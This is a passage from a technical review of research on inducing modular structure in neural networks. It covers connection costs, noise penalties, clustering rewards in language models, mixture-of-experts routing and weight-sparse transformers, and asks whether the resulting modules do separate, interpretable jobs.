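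where d is the distance between two neurons and c is their communicability, a measure of how easily signals can pass between them by all routes, direct and indirect. A weight therefore costs more if it joins distant neurons, or neurons that already communicate well.

The task was a simplified maze in which the network received the location of a goal in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps. The goal then disappeared for 10 steps, after which the network received two possible moves and had to output the one that led closer to the goal. Networks with the spatial cost became more modular than networks with an L1 penalty. Sheeran and colleagues found the same difference in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, trained to recognise spoken digits. They concluded that the structure comes from the cost rather than the task or the type of neuron. But they measured modularity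 with Q, which also rises as wiring gets sparser, so the size of the difference depends partly on whether the networks were equally sparse.

The spatial cost also influenced where the modules formed. L1 networks reached high modularity with many different patterns of weights. The most modular spatial networks concentrated their weight in relatively few connections, and longer connections tended to be weaker (correlation −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end). Sheeran and colleagues suggested that space imposes a particular modular structure. This is a drawback if the aim is to find the parts of a task. Every neuron received the inputs and contributed to the output, so nothing in the design linked one region of the box to one part of the task.

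According to the University of Cambridge announcement of the 2023 paper, the same node could respond to a mixture of the maze's properties, such as several different locations, and some nodes became highly connected hubs. The researchers welcomed both results because real brains have these features. Someone interpreting a network therefore cannot assume that modular wiring produced by a distance cost gives each neuron a single function.

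Much of the later work has used the cost to model brains. Sevenster (2025), in *Cortically Embedded RNNs*, replaced the box with the surfaces of real cortex and measured distances along them. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that only spatially embedded networks predicted brain activity recorded by scanner, and only when the brain regions were in their true positions. In those networks, geometry shaped the wiring first, and its influence weakened as training on the task continued. This is some evidence that a task can make wiring depend less on the layout, but it doesn't show that the wiring then divided to match the parts of the task.

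### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues found a penalty that doesn't require neurons to have positions. They started with noise, because earlier researchers had found that unreliable components in logic networks could drive evolution towards modular solutions.

The main task had four inputs between −2 and 2 and four outputs. Each output was a different, randomly generated function of one input, so four separate small networks could do the task. The experiments used a single network with three hidden layers of 32 units and full connections between layers, which can also do the task by mixing the inputs in its early layers and unmixing them later.

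During training, they added a random number to the activity h of each hidden unit. Its average was zero and its variance was

σ²|h|^α.

When α = 0, the noise is additive, with the same strength at every level of activity. When α = 1, its variance grows in proportion to activity, as it roughly does in some real neurons. Qian and colleagues call this Poisson noise. When α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, and its variance grows with the square of activity.

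The test for modules grouped units in each layer that received input from similar sources. Networks trained with Poisson or multiplicative noise had four clear groups, one for each input, but networks trained with additive noise or no noise did not.

The explanation comes from how noise affects the output. Suppose an output receives signals from hidden units with activities h_j through weights w_j. If unit j has noise η_j, the output changes by Σ w_jη_j. The noise in different units is independent and averages zero, so the expected squared error rises by

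σ² Σ w_j²|h_j|^α.

With additive noise this is σ² Σ w_j², an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. With the other two kinds of noise, each squared weight is multiplied by the activity of its source unit or the square of that activity. Training can therefore reduce the damage from noise by lowering this product.

Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and used the product as a penalty, summed over all the layers:

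cost = Σ w²|h|^α, with α = 1 or 2.

For networks with several layers this is an approximation, because it ignores how noise from one layer passes through the later ones. It still produced modules on the four-function task. They compared it with several alternatives:

| Added during training | Result on the four-function task |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty | No modules |
| L1 penalty | Very sparse wiring, which made the module measure unstable |
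| Penalty on squared activity alone | Modules, but some units stopped responding altogether |
| Penalty on squared weights times activity | Modules |
| Dropout, which switches off each unit 5 per cent of the time | Modules |

Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting. When it switches off a unit, it introduces an error as large as the unit's activity, so the average squared error grows with the square of the activity, as it does with multiplicative noise.

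The combined penalty avoids dead units because an active unit with very small outgoing weights adds almost nothing to the penalty. Such a unit can therefore stay active until it becomes useful during training. A penalty on activity alone would apply in full to the same unit, even though the unit contributes little.

### Why linear networks stay mixed

In the two-input copying network, multiplicative noise does no more to separate the inputs than an L2 penalty does. Whether each hidden unit carries one input or a rotated mixture of both, its squared outgoing weights add up to 1, so the penalty from the noise is the sum of the squared hidden activities. That sum is x₁² + x₂² in both cases because rotation doesn't change it. When Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with multiplicative noise to copy four inputs, its wiring was dense and had no modules.

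With Poisson noise, the penalty in the copying network is the sum of the absolute activities, which depends on the data. If the inputs stay apart, the penalty is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 2 for the input (1, 1). If they mix, it is 1.41 for both. Keeping the inputs apart therefore gives a lower penalty if they are rarely active together. Qian and colleagues found modules in a linear network with Poisson noise when only one input was active in each example.

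Nonlinear networks have no exact solution of this kind. The units in the four-function task passed on positive signals unchanged and reduced negative ones to a tenth of their size. An approximate calculation suggested that the effect should be weaker in units whose output levels off for strong signals, such as tanh units, and simulations with such units did produce less modular networks. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that units specialised less with tanh than with softplus, although their tasks and networks were quite different.

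The penalty also worked when the inputs or outputs did not match the parts of the task. In one version, two of the curves applied to mixtures of two inputs instead of to single inputs. The network did the mixing in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that. In another version, two of the outputs were mixtures of two curves, and the network kept four channels until the last layer and mixed them there. So the penalty confined the mixing to a single layer rather than simply keeping the original inputs apart.

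### The price in accuracy and data

Stronger noise made small networks more modular but less accurate. Qian and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 for the main experiments because it roughly balanced the two effects. The penalty avoids the randomness that slows training with noise, but it still needs a suitable strength.

The demand for data is a more serious obstacle. To discover that an output ignores an input, a network has to compare examples that are close together in all the inputs, and such pairs become rare as the number of inputs grows. If a task has D independent parts, and a network needs about m examples to learn one part alone, Qian and colleagues estimated that finding the division takes a number of examples proportional to

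D × m^D.

If m is 10, this gives 200 examples for two parts, 40,000 for four and 800 million for eight. The simulations also showed exponential growth. If a designer knew the division in advance and built a separate network for each part, about m examples could be enough, because each example contains information about every part. The penalty therefore finds a division that nobody has specified, but it still needs a large amount of data to do so.

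Networks trained with the penalty became modular once they had enough data, and at about the same point they began to withstand noise better than networks trained with L2. In a mixed network, the effects of an irrelevant input may cancel exactly in normal operation, but noise disrupts this.

Qian and colleagues found another benefit, better generalization, in networks they had divided by hand. They trained networks on two opposite quarters of a bell-shaped surface whose height depends on two inputs. Networks with a separate path for each input usually predicted the other two quarters almost as well, while fully connected networks did much worse there. But *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports that imposing modules on a network's recurrent connections, without changing their number, had no effect on performance. It suggests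 that such wiring is efficient when connections are costly but otherwise only adds a constraint.

### Which data favour separate neurons?

The examples with Poisson noise suggest that a penalty may produce modules on one dataset and not on another. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) derived the exact condition under which modules form in a simple type of network. The network linearly encodes a list of variables, s₁, s₂ and so on, in the activity of its neurons, and a linear readout must be able to recover the variables perfectly. Activity can't be negative, like a real neuron's firing rate. Training minimises the average squared activity plus an L2 penalty on the weights. Dorrell and colleagues call the result modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

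The answer turns on how much constant activity a neuron needs to stay above zero. A neuron that mixes two variables has activity

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b,

where b has to be large enough to offset the lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. The alternative is two neurons with activities w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. If the variables are uncorrelated and average zero, mixing uses less energy when b² < b₁² + b₂².

Suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two separate neurons, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, each have an average squared activity of 2, for a total of 4. A mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b, needs b = 2 to keep its activity from going negative, because both variables can be −1 at once. Its activity is then 4, 2, 2 or 0, with an average square of 6, so the separate neurons incur a smaller penalty.

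Now suppose the points are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The separate neurons each have an average squared activity of 1.5, for a total of 3. A mixed neuron needs only b = 1, because the variables never reach their lowest values together. Its activity is either 2 or 0, with an average square of 2, so mixing has the lower penalty. The variables are uncorrelated in both datasets, so a lack of correlation alone doesn't make the network modular.

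For the general condition, shift every variable so that its average is zero, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best network is modular if and only if every set of weights that mixes two or more variables satisfies

(min Σ w_js_j)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_jw_k⟨s_js_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s_j)².

Here "min" is the lowest value in the dataset and ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the dataset. In both examples the term with averages is zero. For the first dataset, the left side is (|w₁| + |w₂|)², which always exceeds w₁² + w₂². For the second, the left side is only the larger of w₁² and w₂², so the condition fails.

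The strength of the L2 penalty does not appear in the condition, and as in Qian and colleagues' experiments, this penalty does not create the modules. But the two approaches can give different results on the same data. The four points that favour mixing here favour separation in a linear network with Poisson noise, because its neurons can have negative activity and don't need the constant b. Whether a penalty produces modules therefore depends on the dataset.

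If the data include, for every pair of variables, all four combinations of their highest and lowest values, the variables get separate neurons even if they are correlated. This simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dorrell and colleagues showed how much the extremes matter by removing a single critical point from a dataset, which changed the best network from modular to mixed.

They tested the idea by training nonlinear networks on a version of the what and where task. Each image had one lit pixel, and the network had to report which region of the image the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, and activity kept from going negative, each hidden unit specialised in one of the two answers. Without these constraints, the units did not specialise. Removing the corner combinations of region and position from the training data made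 the units increasingly mix the two. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not, even though this changed the data more drastically.

In another experiment, recurrent networks had to track their own position in a room and their displacement from a reward. When the rewards were always in one of two fixed places, neurons mixed the two kinds of information. Adding some rooms with randomly placed rewards kept the two kinds in separate neurons, even though position and reward were still correlated overall.

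Someone who wanted separate neurons for two variables could therefore try adding training examples that cover every combination of the variables' extreme values. It is less clear how many examples they would need, because the condition assumes that the network recovers every variable perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error in exchange for lower costs, the networks ignored very rare points, so a handful of extreme examples might have no effect.

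## Can these pressures shape agents and language models, and at what price?

A connection cost can divide a small navigating agent into parts that each control one direction of movement, but it lowers the agent's success rate by about 1 to 13 per cent. Results from language models are weaker. Training can push most of a layer's weight into separate blocks, but in the models tested, the blocks did not have separate functions. Setting nearly all the weights to zero makes the circuits behind simple behaviours about 16 times smaller, but such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability.

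### Agents that move around a grid

In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its weights to earn more reward from its actions. Its policy network maps what it observes to an action. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle's *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a version of Liu and colleagues' brain-inspired modular training to policy networks with two hidden layers of 32 units.

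The experiments used three environments. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second was a three-dimensional version of this task on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid. In the third, the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. The network received the coordinates of each object relative to the agent, and each action moved the agent one step along one axis. The reward was 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the average reward per episode equaled the success rate.

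Liu and colleagues had charged for each weight's size multiplied by its length. Soligo and colleagues put this product inside a logarithm:

cost = Σ log((d − d_s)|w| + 1),

where d is the length of the connection and d_s is a constant that adjusts how much length matters compared with the size of the weight.

The logarithmic penalty is lower for one large weight than for two small ones with the same total. In Kashtan and colleagues' smallest example, the L1 penalty was the same for one weight of 1 as for two weights of 1/2. If d − d_s is 1, the logarithmic penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the single weight and 2 log 1.5 ≈ 0.81 for the pair, so it favours the modular solution.

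The connection cost was zero for the first fifth of training and then rose to full strength over the next tenth. As in Liu and colleagues' method, the program periodically swapped neurons within a layer to shorten the most important connections. After 4 million steps, it deleted the weakest weights and neurons, and the network trained for another 2 million steps without the cost.

Soligo and colleagues repeated this with different full strengths of the connection cost. As the cost increased, the networks began to divide by axis of movement, at first only in the later layers. The inputs for each coordinate ended up next to the actions that moved the agent along that axis. In both obstacle environments, the modules separated completely at high costs. In the key environment, both modules continued to use the input that identified the correct key, because the agent needs to know which key to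 approach to move correctly along either axis.

These are the changes at the point where modules appeared, compared with networks trained without the cost:

| Environment | Fall in average return | Fall in number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, two dimensions | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| Moving obstacles, three dimensions | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Two keys | 0.8% | 89% |

Training also took 17 per cent longer on average, mostly because of the extra cost term.

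The structure of the tasks probably explains why performance fell so much more in the environments with obstacles. To approach a key, an agent can deal with horizontal and vertical distance separately. To avoid an obstacle, it has to combine them, because an obstacle to the right blocks a step to the right only if it is at the same height. Two fully separate modules cannot do this. Soligo and colleagues found that as the cost rose, the networks prioritized the goal's position more and the obstacles less. A strong connection cost can therefore make an agent more modular by making it less responsive to hazards.

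### Testing the agents' modules

To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues first used a standard algorithm to search for a division with a high Q. The algorithm often cut a single module in two between layers, so they merged neighbouring modules whenever this improved a score. The score combined isolation, the share of a module's total weight that stays inside it, with how well the division matched groups of neurons whose activity rose and fell together.

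They then damaged one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50, which in effect switched it off, and watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. In one three-dimensional network, this reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In a key network with a strong connection cost, switching off a module reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. The separation was less clean in a key network with a weaker cost, where switching off one module reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but switching off the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

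Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module did more harm than switching it off, because the agent moved the wrong way along that axis instead of not moving along it. In the key network with the strong cost, the ratio of successful to failed up and down moves was 37 to 1 with the module intact, 9 to 1 with it switched off, and 1 to 103 with its signs reversed.

This is much better evidence of functional modularity than a high Q, because damaging a given part had a specific, predictable effect. In the obstacle environments, switching off a module lowered the success rate but did not increase the share of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining modules still produced sensible actions.

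But the task made these modules unusually easy to find and name, because the inputs were separate coordinates and the actions were already sorted by axis. An agent that saw the grid through a camera would first have to work out the coordinates, and the experiments don't show whether its network would divide in the same way.

Soligo and colleagues did not measure whether the modules helped people predict or correct the agents. They came closest with an agent that played the video game Pong. Its network formed a single sparse module with a strong connection from the opponent's position. The agent had learned to rely on an opponent that always followed the ball, so it would have been vulnerable to one that didn't. When they removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent, its performance fell only slightly. The diagnosis was useful, but other researchers had already found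 the same flaw, and sparse wiring was enough to reveal it without any division into modules.

### Clusters chosen in advance

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary units, which process each position separately.

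Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to make the ordinary layers modular. They divided the units into equal blocks before training, usually four, and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them:

C = (sum of squared weights inside blocks) / (sum of all squared weights),

total loss = task loss − λC.

C is 1/k when weights are spread evenly over k blocks and 1 when no weight crosses between blocks. Unlike gradient routing, in which designers decide what each part of a network should learn, this reward does not specify what each block should learn.

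Ordinary training gave almost no clustering of this kind. Golechha and colleagues used an algorithm to look for four clusters in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and found a C of 0.24, about what an arbitrary division would give. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, with the reward included. After two passes through the data, C was 0.97. With eight clusters, C rose from 0.12 to 0.95.

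They also trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It solved the task completely with all its components fully clustered.

These scores show that gradient descent can rearrange a transformer's wiring when C is part of what it optimises, but not that the blocks do different things. C can be just as high when each block does a little of everything. Golechha and colleagues therefore tested whether a block was sufficient for some part of the task by switching off all the others, and whether it was necessary by switching off that block alone.

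In a network trained with the reward on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But the same test found that blocks also specialised in particular classes in a network trained without the reward, so the experiment does not show that clustering the weights caused the specialisation.

They found even less in language models. When they fine-tuned Gemma-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on chemistry questions, the blocks hardly specialised in any type of question, with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse. They still concluded that clustering did not reduce overall performance in the models they studied, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemma result.

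In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, no block in the tested layer could handle 80 per cent of the examples by itself, a worse result than in the unclustered version. Another measurement, of how many blocks could each handle an example alone, is difficult to use because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of it.

The clustered networks had smaller circuits. For each class in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection the network could do without and counted the remaining parameters. The circuits in the unclustered network were 61 per cent larger on average. By their count, the connections between blocks made up only about 0.4 per cent of the parameters, so removing those connections could not account for the difference. Training with the reward must have changed how the rest of the network worked. They limited this test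 to small image networks because the method of removing connections takes a lot of computation.

Each block was also confined to one layer. After each clustered layer in GPT-2 or Gemma, later parts of the model can combine the outputs of all four blocks, so a job need not stay in one block from input to output. Golechha and colleagues suggested that their reward may work at the wrong level of detail. They noted that blocks could span several layers if each layer's output clusters matched the next layer's input clusters.

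Separate blocks also reduce a layer's capacity. A layer can represent many more features than it has units if each feature is a direction in the layer's joint activity, because the directions can overlap slightly. The number of nearly independent directions grows exponentially with the number of units. When n units are divided into k blocks, each block has only the directions available with n/k units, and the layer's total is the sum of the blocks' totals instead of their product. Golechha and colleagues saw this as an advantage for interpretation, since there are fewer features to search through. It may also explain worse performance in a language model that needs a great many features.

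### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, took the clustering results as a reason to control which units the network uses rather than its weights. They divided a layer of 512 units into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each image, they kept the output of the module with the strongest activity and set the others to zero.

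Left to itself, this rule tends to collapse. A module that responds slightly more strongly than the rest wins more images, learns more from them, and wins still more. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore added a cost:

routing cost = H(one image) − H(whole batch).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(one image) is the uncertainty about which module a given image will use, averaged over the batch. H(whole batch) is the uncertainty about which module an image will use if one knows only how often the batch uses each module.

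With four modules, H is 0 when one module is certain to be chosen and log 4 ≈ 1.39 when all four are equally likely. If one module is certain to be chosen for each image, and the four are chosen equally often across the images, the loss term is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, its lowest possible value. If the same module is certain to be chosen for every image, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If all four modules are equally likely for every image, it is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. This term does not use the images' labels, though the ordinary classification loss does.

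They tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, using an image network with about 1.6 million weights in its fully connected layers. The network's accuracy with modules was within about one percentage point of its accuracy without them. Categories of the same general kind, such as different dogs or different vehicles, used the same module about three times as often as chance would predict. Increasing the number of modules divided these groups more finely.

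The winner-take-all rule mattered during training because it kept the modules from relying on one another. When Rossigneux and Haroun instead trained networks with every module active and applied the rule only afterwards, the modules still responded to different categories but did not work well alone. Different activity for different inputs is therefore not enough to show that a network has independent parts.

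This is the clearest case of modules acquiring different roles with little loss of accuracy, but the designers supplied much of the structure. They set the number of modules and allowed only one to be active, and training determined which images each module handled. All the modules shared the other layers. Modules in the retina task are steps in a calculation, whereas here each module performs the same general step for a different set of images.

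Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialisation by how much the choice of module reveals about an image's category. Specialisation in this sense makes a module easier to label, but they did not test whether the label helps predict the network's mistakes.

### What do experts in language models specialise in?

Many large language models have built-in modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of several separate networks called experts. A small router selects a few experts for each token, so the model can have very many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. Engineers adopted this design for efficiency, but researchers can also use it to test what built-in modules learn to do.

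In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert specializes in a subject, such as medicine or mathematics. They used two models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, which have about 20 billion and 7 billion parameters.

They first broke down each model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild that activity from a few active features in a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select that expert, generated a short description of each, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 topics.

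If an expert handled a single coherent subject, its 20 features should all fall into one topic. If the features had nothing to do with one another, they would cover about 16.6 topics by chance:

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

The averages were 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, closer to random scatter than to one topic per expert. An expert on a single subject could still score somewhat above 1, because a broad subject could cover several of the 50 topics. The experts do specialise, since particular features predict when the router will select them, but each one handles a mix of mostly unrelated things. These figures come from one layer in each model.

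Lasy and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting this. First, unrelated subjects rarely come up at the same time, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Second, training usually penalises a model for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the model can avoid this penalty only by sending tokens from the same subject to different experts.

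Rossigneux and Haroun's cost also rewards using all modules equally, yet their modules grouped related categories together. The difference may come from the data. A batch of 128 photographs from 100 categories contains many kinds of object, so the network can use its modules equally without splitting the dog categories among them. Text also contains far more distinct subjects and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them.

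Lasy and colleagues could still partly explain the routing by listing several features for each expert. They gave these lists to a language model and scored how well it predicted when the expert would be active. The lists scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, where explanations based on the tokens each expert usually receives scored 0.30. So the built-in boundaries make it easy to see which expert is running, but understanding what it does still requires a tool for finding features inside the model.

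### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied pressure to individual connections instead of blocks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they limited how many weights in a language model could be nonzero. Gradient descent cannot minimize the number of connections, so they enforced the limit directly. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit started at the full number of weights and tightened gradually. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also set the activity of about three quarters of the units to zero at any moment.

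The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tests, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still pass when every unit outside it was frozen at its average activity.

The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code. When Gao and colleagues deleted a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the circuit's test fell sharply, which showed that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

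The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is active for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average, and also when a comment earlier in the code contains stray opening brackets. The model failed in both cases. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

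This is the strongest test of understanding in these studies, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes and then observed them. Understanding a circuit is still slow, however. Each of the three they studied closely took a researcher about a day of work, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

Sparsity made these circuits smaller, but it is unclear whether it produced modules. A module needs few connections to the rest of the network, and a small circuit can have many. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also found that, especially in more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that took part in other tasks. They measured the size of the circuit for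 each task, not whether the whole model divides into groups. Their results are consistent with those from Qian and colleagues' small networks, in which an L1 penalty produced sparse wiring without clear groups.

Follow-up work has studied even smaller units, individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This would let someone read a sparse model one connection at a time. But a large model would still have very many connections to read, and grouping them into modules is one way to shorten the task.

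### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Some of this inefficiency comes from methods that could improve. For example, many neurons stop responding during training, which wastes their capacity. But Gao and colleagues thought that networks with scattered non-zero weights would probably never come close to the efficiency of dense ones, and that training a frontier model this way would be infeasible.

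In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because training has more places to put each connection. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They therefore tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translated activity in each model into activity in the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and carried that change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. If the method becomes reliable, developers might build a sparse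 counterpart only for the behaviour that matters most, such as deception, without having to make the whole model sparse. So far, the evidence is two preliminary experiments with four-layer models.

### How large can the networks be?

The largest networks in which these pressures have been shown to work depend on the result one wants. For smaller circuits, the largest are Gao and colleagues' language models, with up to tens of millions of non-zero weights. For modules with different roles, the largest is Rossigneux and Haroun's image network, which has at most a few million weights, and whose module boundaries they set in advance. Where training also had to find the boundaries, the largest networks here with tested roles are Soligo and colleagues' agents, with 32 units per hidden layer. Golechha and colleagues applied their reward to a model with a billion parameters, but found neither specialisation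 nor better performance.

Small language models may be a poor guide to larger ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing large models, trained without any special pressure towards modules, use more of the same components for two tasks from the same domain than for two from different domains. The same analysis of GPT-2 small on 46 tasks found an effect at most about a tenth as strong. This effect came entirely from language tasks, the only domain in which GPT-2 performed above chance.

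A model can hardly have separate parts for abilities it lacks, so the absence of specialised blocks in GPT-2 is weak evidence of what the same reward would do in a model several hundred times larger. An experiment on a large model would also need a comparison model trained without the reward, since some organisation by domain would be there anyway. Even if tasks within a domain share more components than tasks in different domains, the model may not have separate modules, because tasks in different domains can still share many components.

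These studies all changed the penalty on weights, the number of weights or the choice of active units, and none used modularly varying goals. Standard language-model training is not a close substitute, because it mixes tasks and the text usually indicates which one is current. A language-model version of the digit-adding test of RMVG would need many tasks that share intermediate steps, presented in blocks, with nothing in the text to indicate which combination applies. It would also need a comparison model trained on the same tasks in mixed order, to separate the effect of switching tasks from that of learning many tasks.

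## Do modules in the wiring do separate jobs?

Modules in the wiring often have overlapping jobs. In small networks built as two halves, the halves divide the work clearly only when very few connections join them. Ordinary training can also give a network two copies of the same operation in different places. Conversely, a network can keep two functions separate even when every neuron seems to mix them.

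### How few connections must join two halves?

In the two-part networks that Béna and Goodman trained on pairs of digits, Q depends only on p, the fraction of possible cross-connections present in each direction:

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

It runs from 0, when every cross-connection is present, to almost 0.5, when only one remains in each direction. With 100 neurons in each half, the results were as follows:

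| Cross-connections in each direction | Q | Specialisation of the halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (all) | 0 | Lowest |
| About 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none on any measure |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | One measure begins to rise substantially |
| 100 | 0.49 | The other two measures begin to rise |

Q therefore covered 98 per cent of its range before two of the three measures began to rise.

Each measure compares how closely a half is tied to its own digit with how closely it is tied to the other half's digit:

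specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other).

For one measure, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network, retrained only the last set of weights to name a single digit, and recorded the accuracy. A half that named its own digit correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other digit 30 per cent of the time would score (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The signals had to pass through a bottleneck of five neurons. Without it, retraining worked very well even on a half with random weights, because its 100 neurons retained so much of the image.

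Another measure was the number of weights left in each half after removing all but the 5 per cent most useful for naming a digit. The last measure was how similar a half's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other could change.

The task may partly explain why the threshold is so extreme. The halves need to exchange only one bit, and 100 connections can carry far more, so each half can easily also learn the other's digit. Béna and Goodman suggested testing tasks that require more communication, where the threshold might be different.

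The published version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), used networks with 25 neurons in each half and replaced the count of useful weights with a damage test. The halves were still only weakly specialised at a Q above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum.

A connection cost makes modules more likely to do separate jobs because it removes links between them, but a fairly high Q does not show that it has removed enough. With a connection cost, Clune and colleagues' retina networks had a median Q of 0.42, but their modules separated the left and right pixels in only 56 per cent of runs.

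### What else makes the halves specialise?

In the published version, Béna and Goodman also varied the size of the halves, the data and the network's design. The number of cross-connections affected specialisation most when each half saw only its own digit. When both halves saw both digits, the size of the halves had the most effect, and they specialised once a half had too few neurons to recognise both digits.

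The more often the two digits were the same, the less the halves specialised, because each digit could then often be guessed from the other. Giving the halves letters from two different sets made them specialise more, presumably because learning one set is less help in learning the other.

Measured specialisation also depended on how the network produced its answer. In one design, each half had its own output, and the network used the output of the more confident half. One half often came to supply every answer, so it needed information about both digits and scored as less specialised. Béna and Goodman pointed out that producing the answer and supplying context are arguably separate jobs, a division their measures did not detect.

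Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single example. If many connections joined the halves, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to exchange signals. With noisy images it kept falling, because each new glimpse gave the halves more to exchange. While only one digit had appeared, both halves began to specialise in it. A label such as "the part that recognises the left digit" may therefore stop being accurate within a few steps.

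### Several calculations in one network

Béna and Goodman set the boundary between the halves in advance, but *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* describes networks in which any boundaries had to form during training. The networks had three hidden layers of 300 units and took two seven-bit binary inputs, a and b. They had to give five answers at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each answer had its own group of outputs, and an L1 penalty made the wiring sparse.

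To find the part of the network behind each answer, the researchers set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each answer changed. For each answer, they then kept no more than a quarter of the weights in each layer, choosing the most important ones, set the rest to zero, and tested what remained. Across 30 networks, the part kept for one answer still produced it fairly accurately and did worse on the other four. The pattern was similar with logical rules, with handwritten digits as inputs, and in a very small transformer.

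The failure on the other four answers is weaker evidence of separate modules than it looks. A weight leading into the outputs for ab cannot affect the outputs for a + b, so the procedure deletes it when isolating the part for a + b. The outputs for ab then receive no signal from the rest of the network, so they would fail even if all five answers relied on the same hidden units.

A better guide is a score the researchers calculated for each layer of weights. It is 0 if the important weights affect all five answers equally and 1 if each affects only one answer. Without a penalty, the median score was between 0.28 and 0.38 in every layer of weights leading into hidden units. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, it reached 0.88 in the last of these layers, but the first remained only weakly specialised. An L2 penalty of the same strength gave lower scores than L1 in the later layers.

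Sparsity therefore produced a division of labour, but mainly near the outputs, where the designers had already separated the answers. The early layers stayed shared, and the experiments did not show whether the shared weights computed recognisable intermediate results.

The researchers used the fifth answer, a(a + b), to test whether the parts were reusable. They fed the output of the part for a + b into the part for ab, together with a. With the stronger penalties, this chain computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the whole network did, without retraining. Computing a² and ab separately and then adding them also worked.

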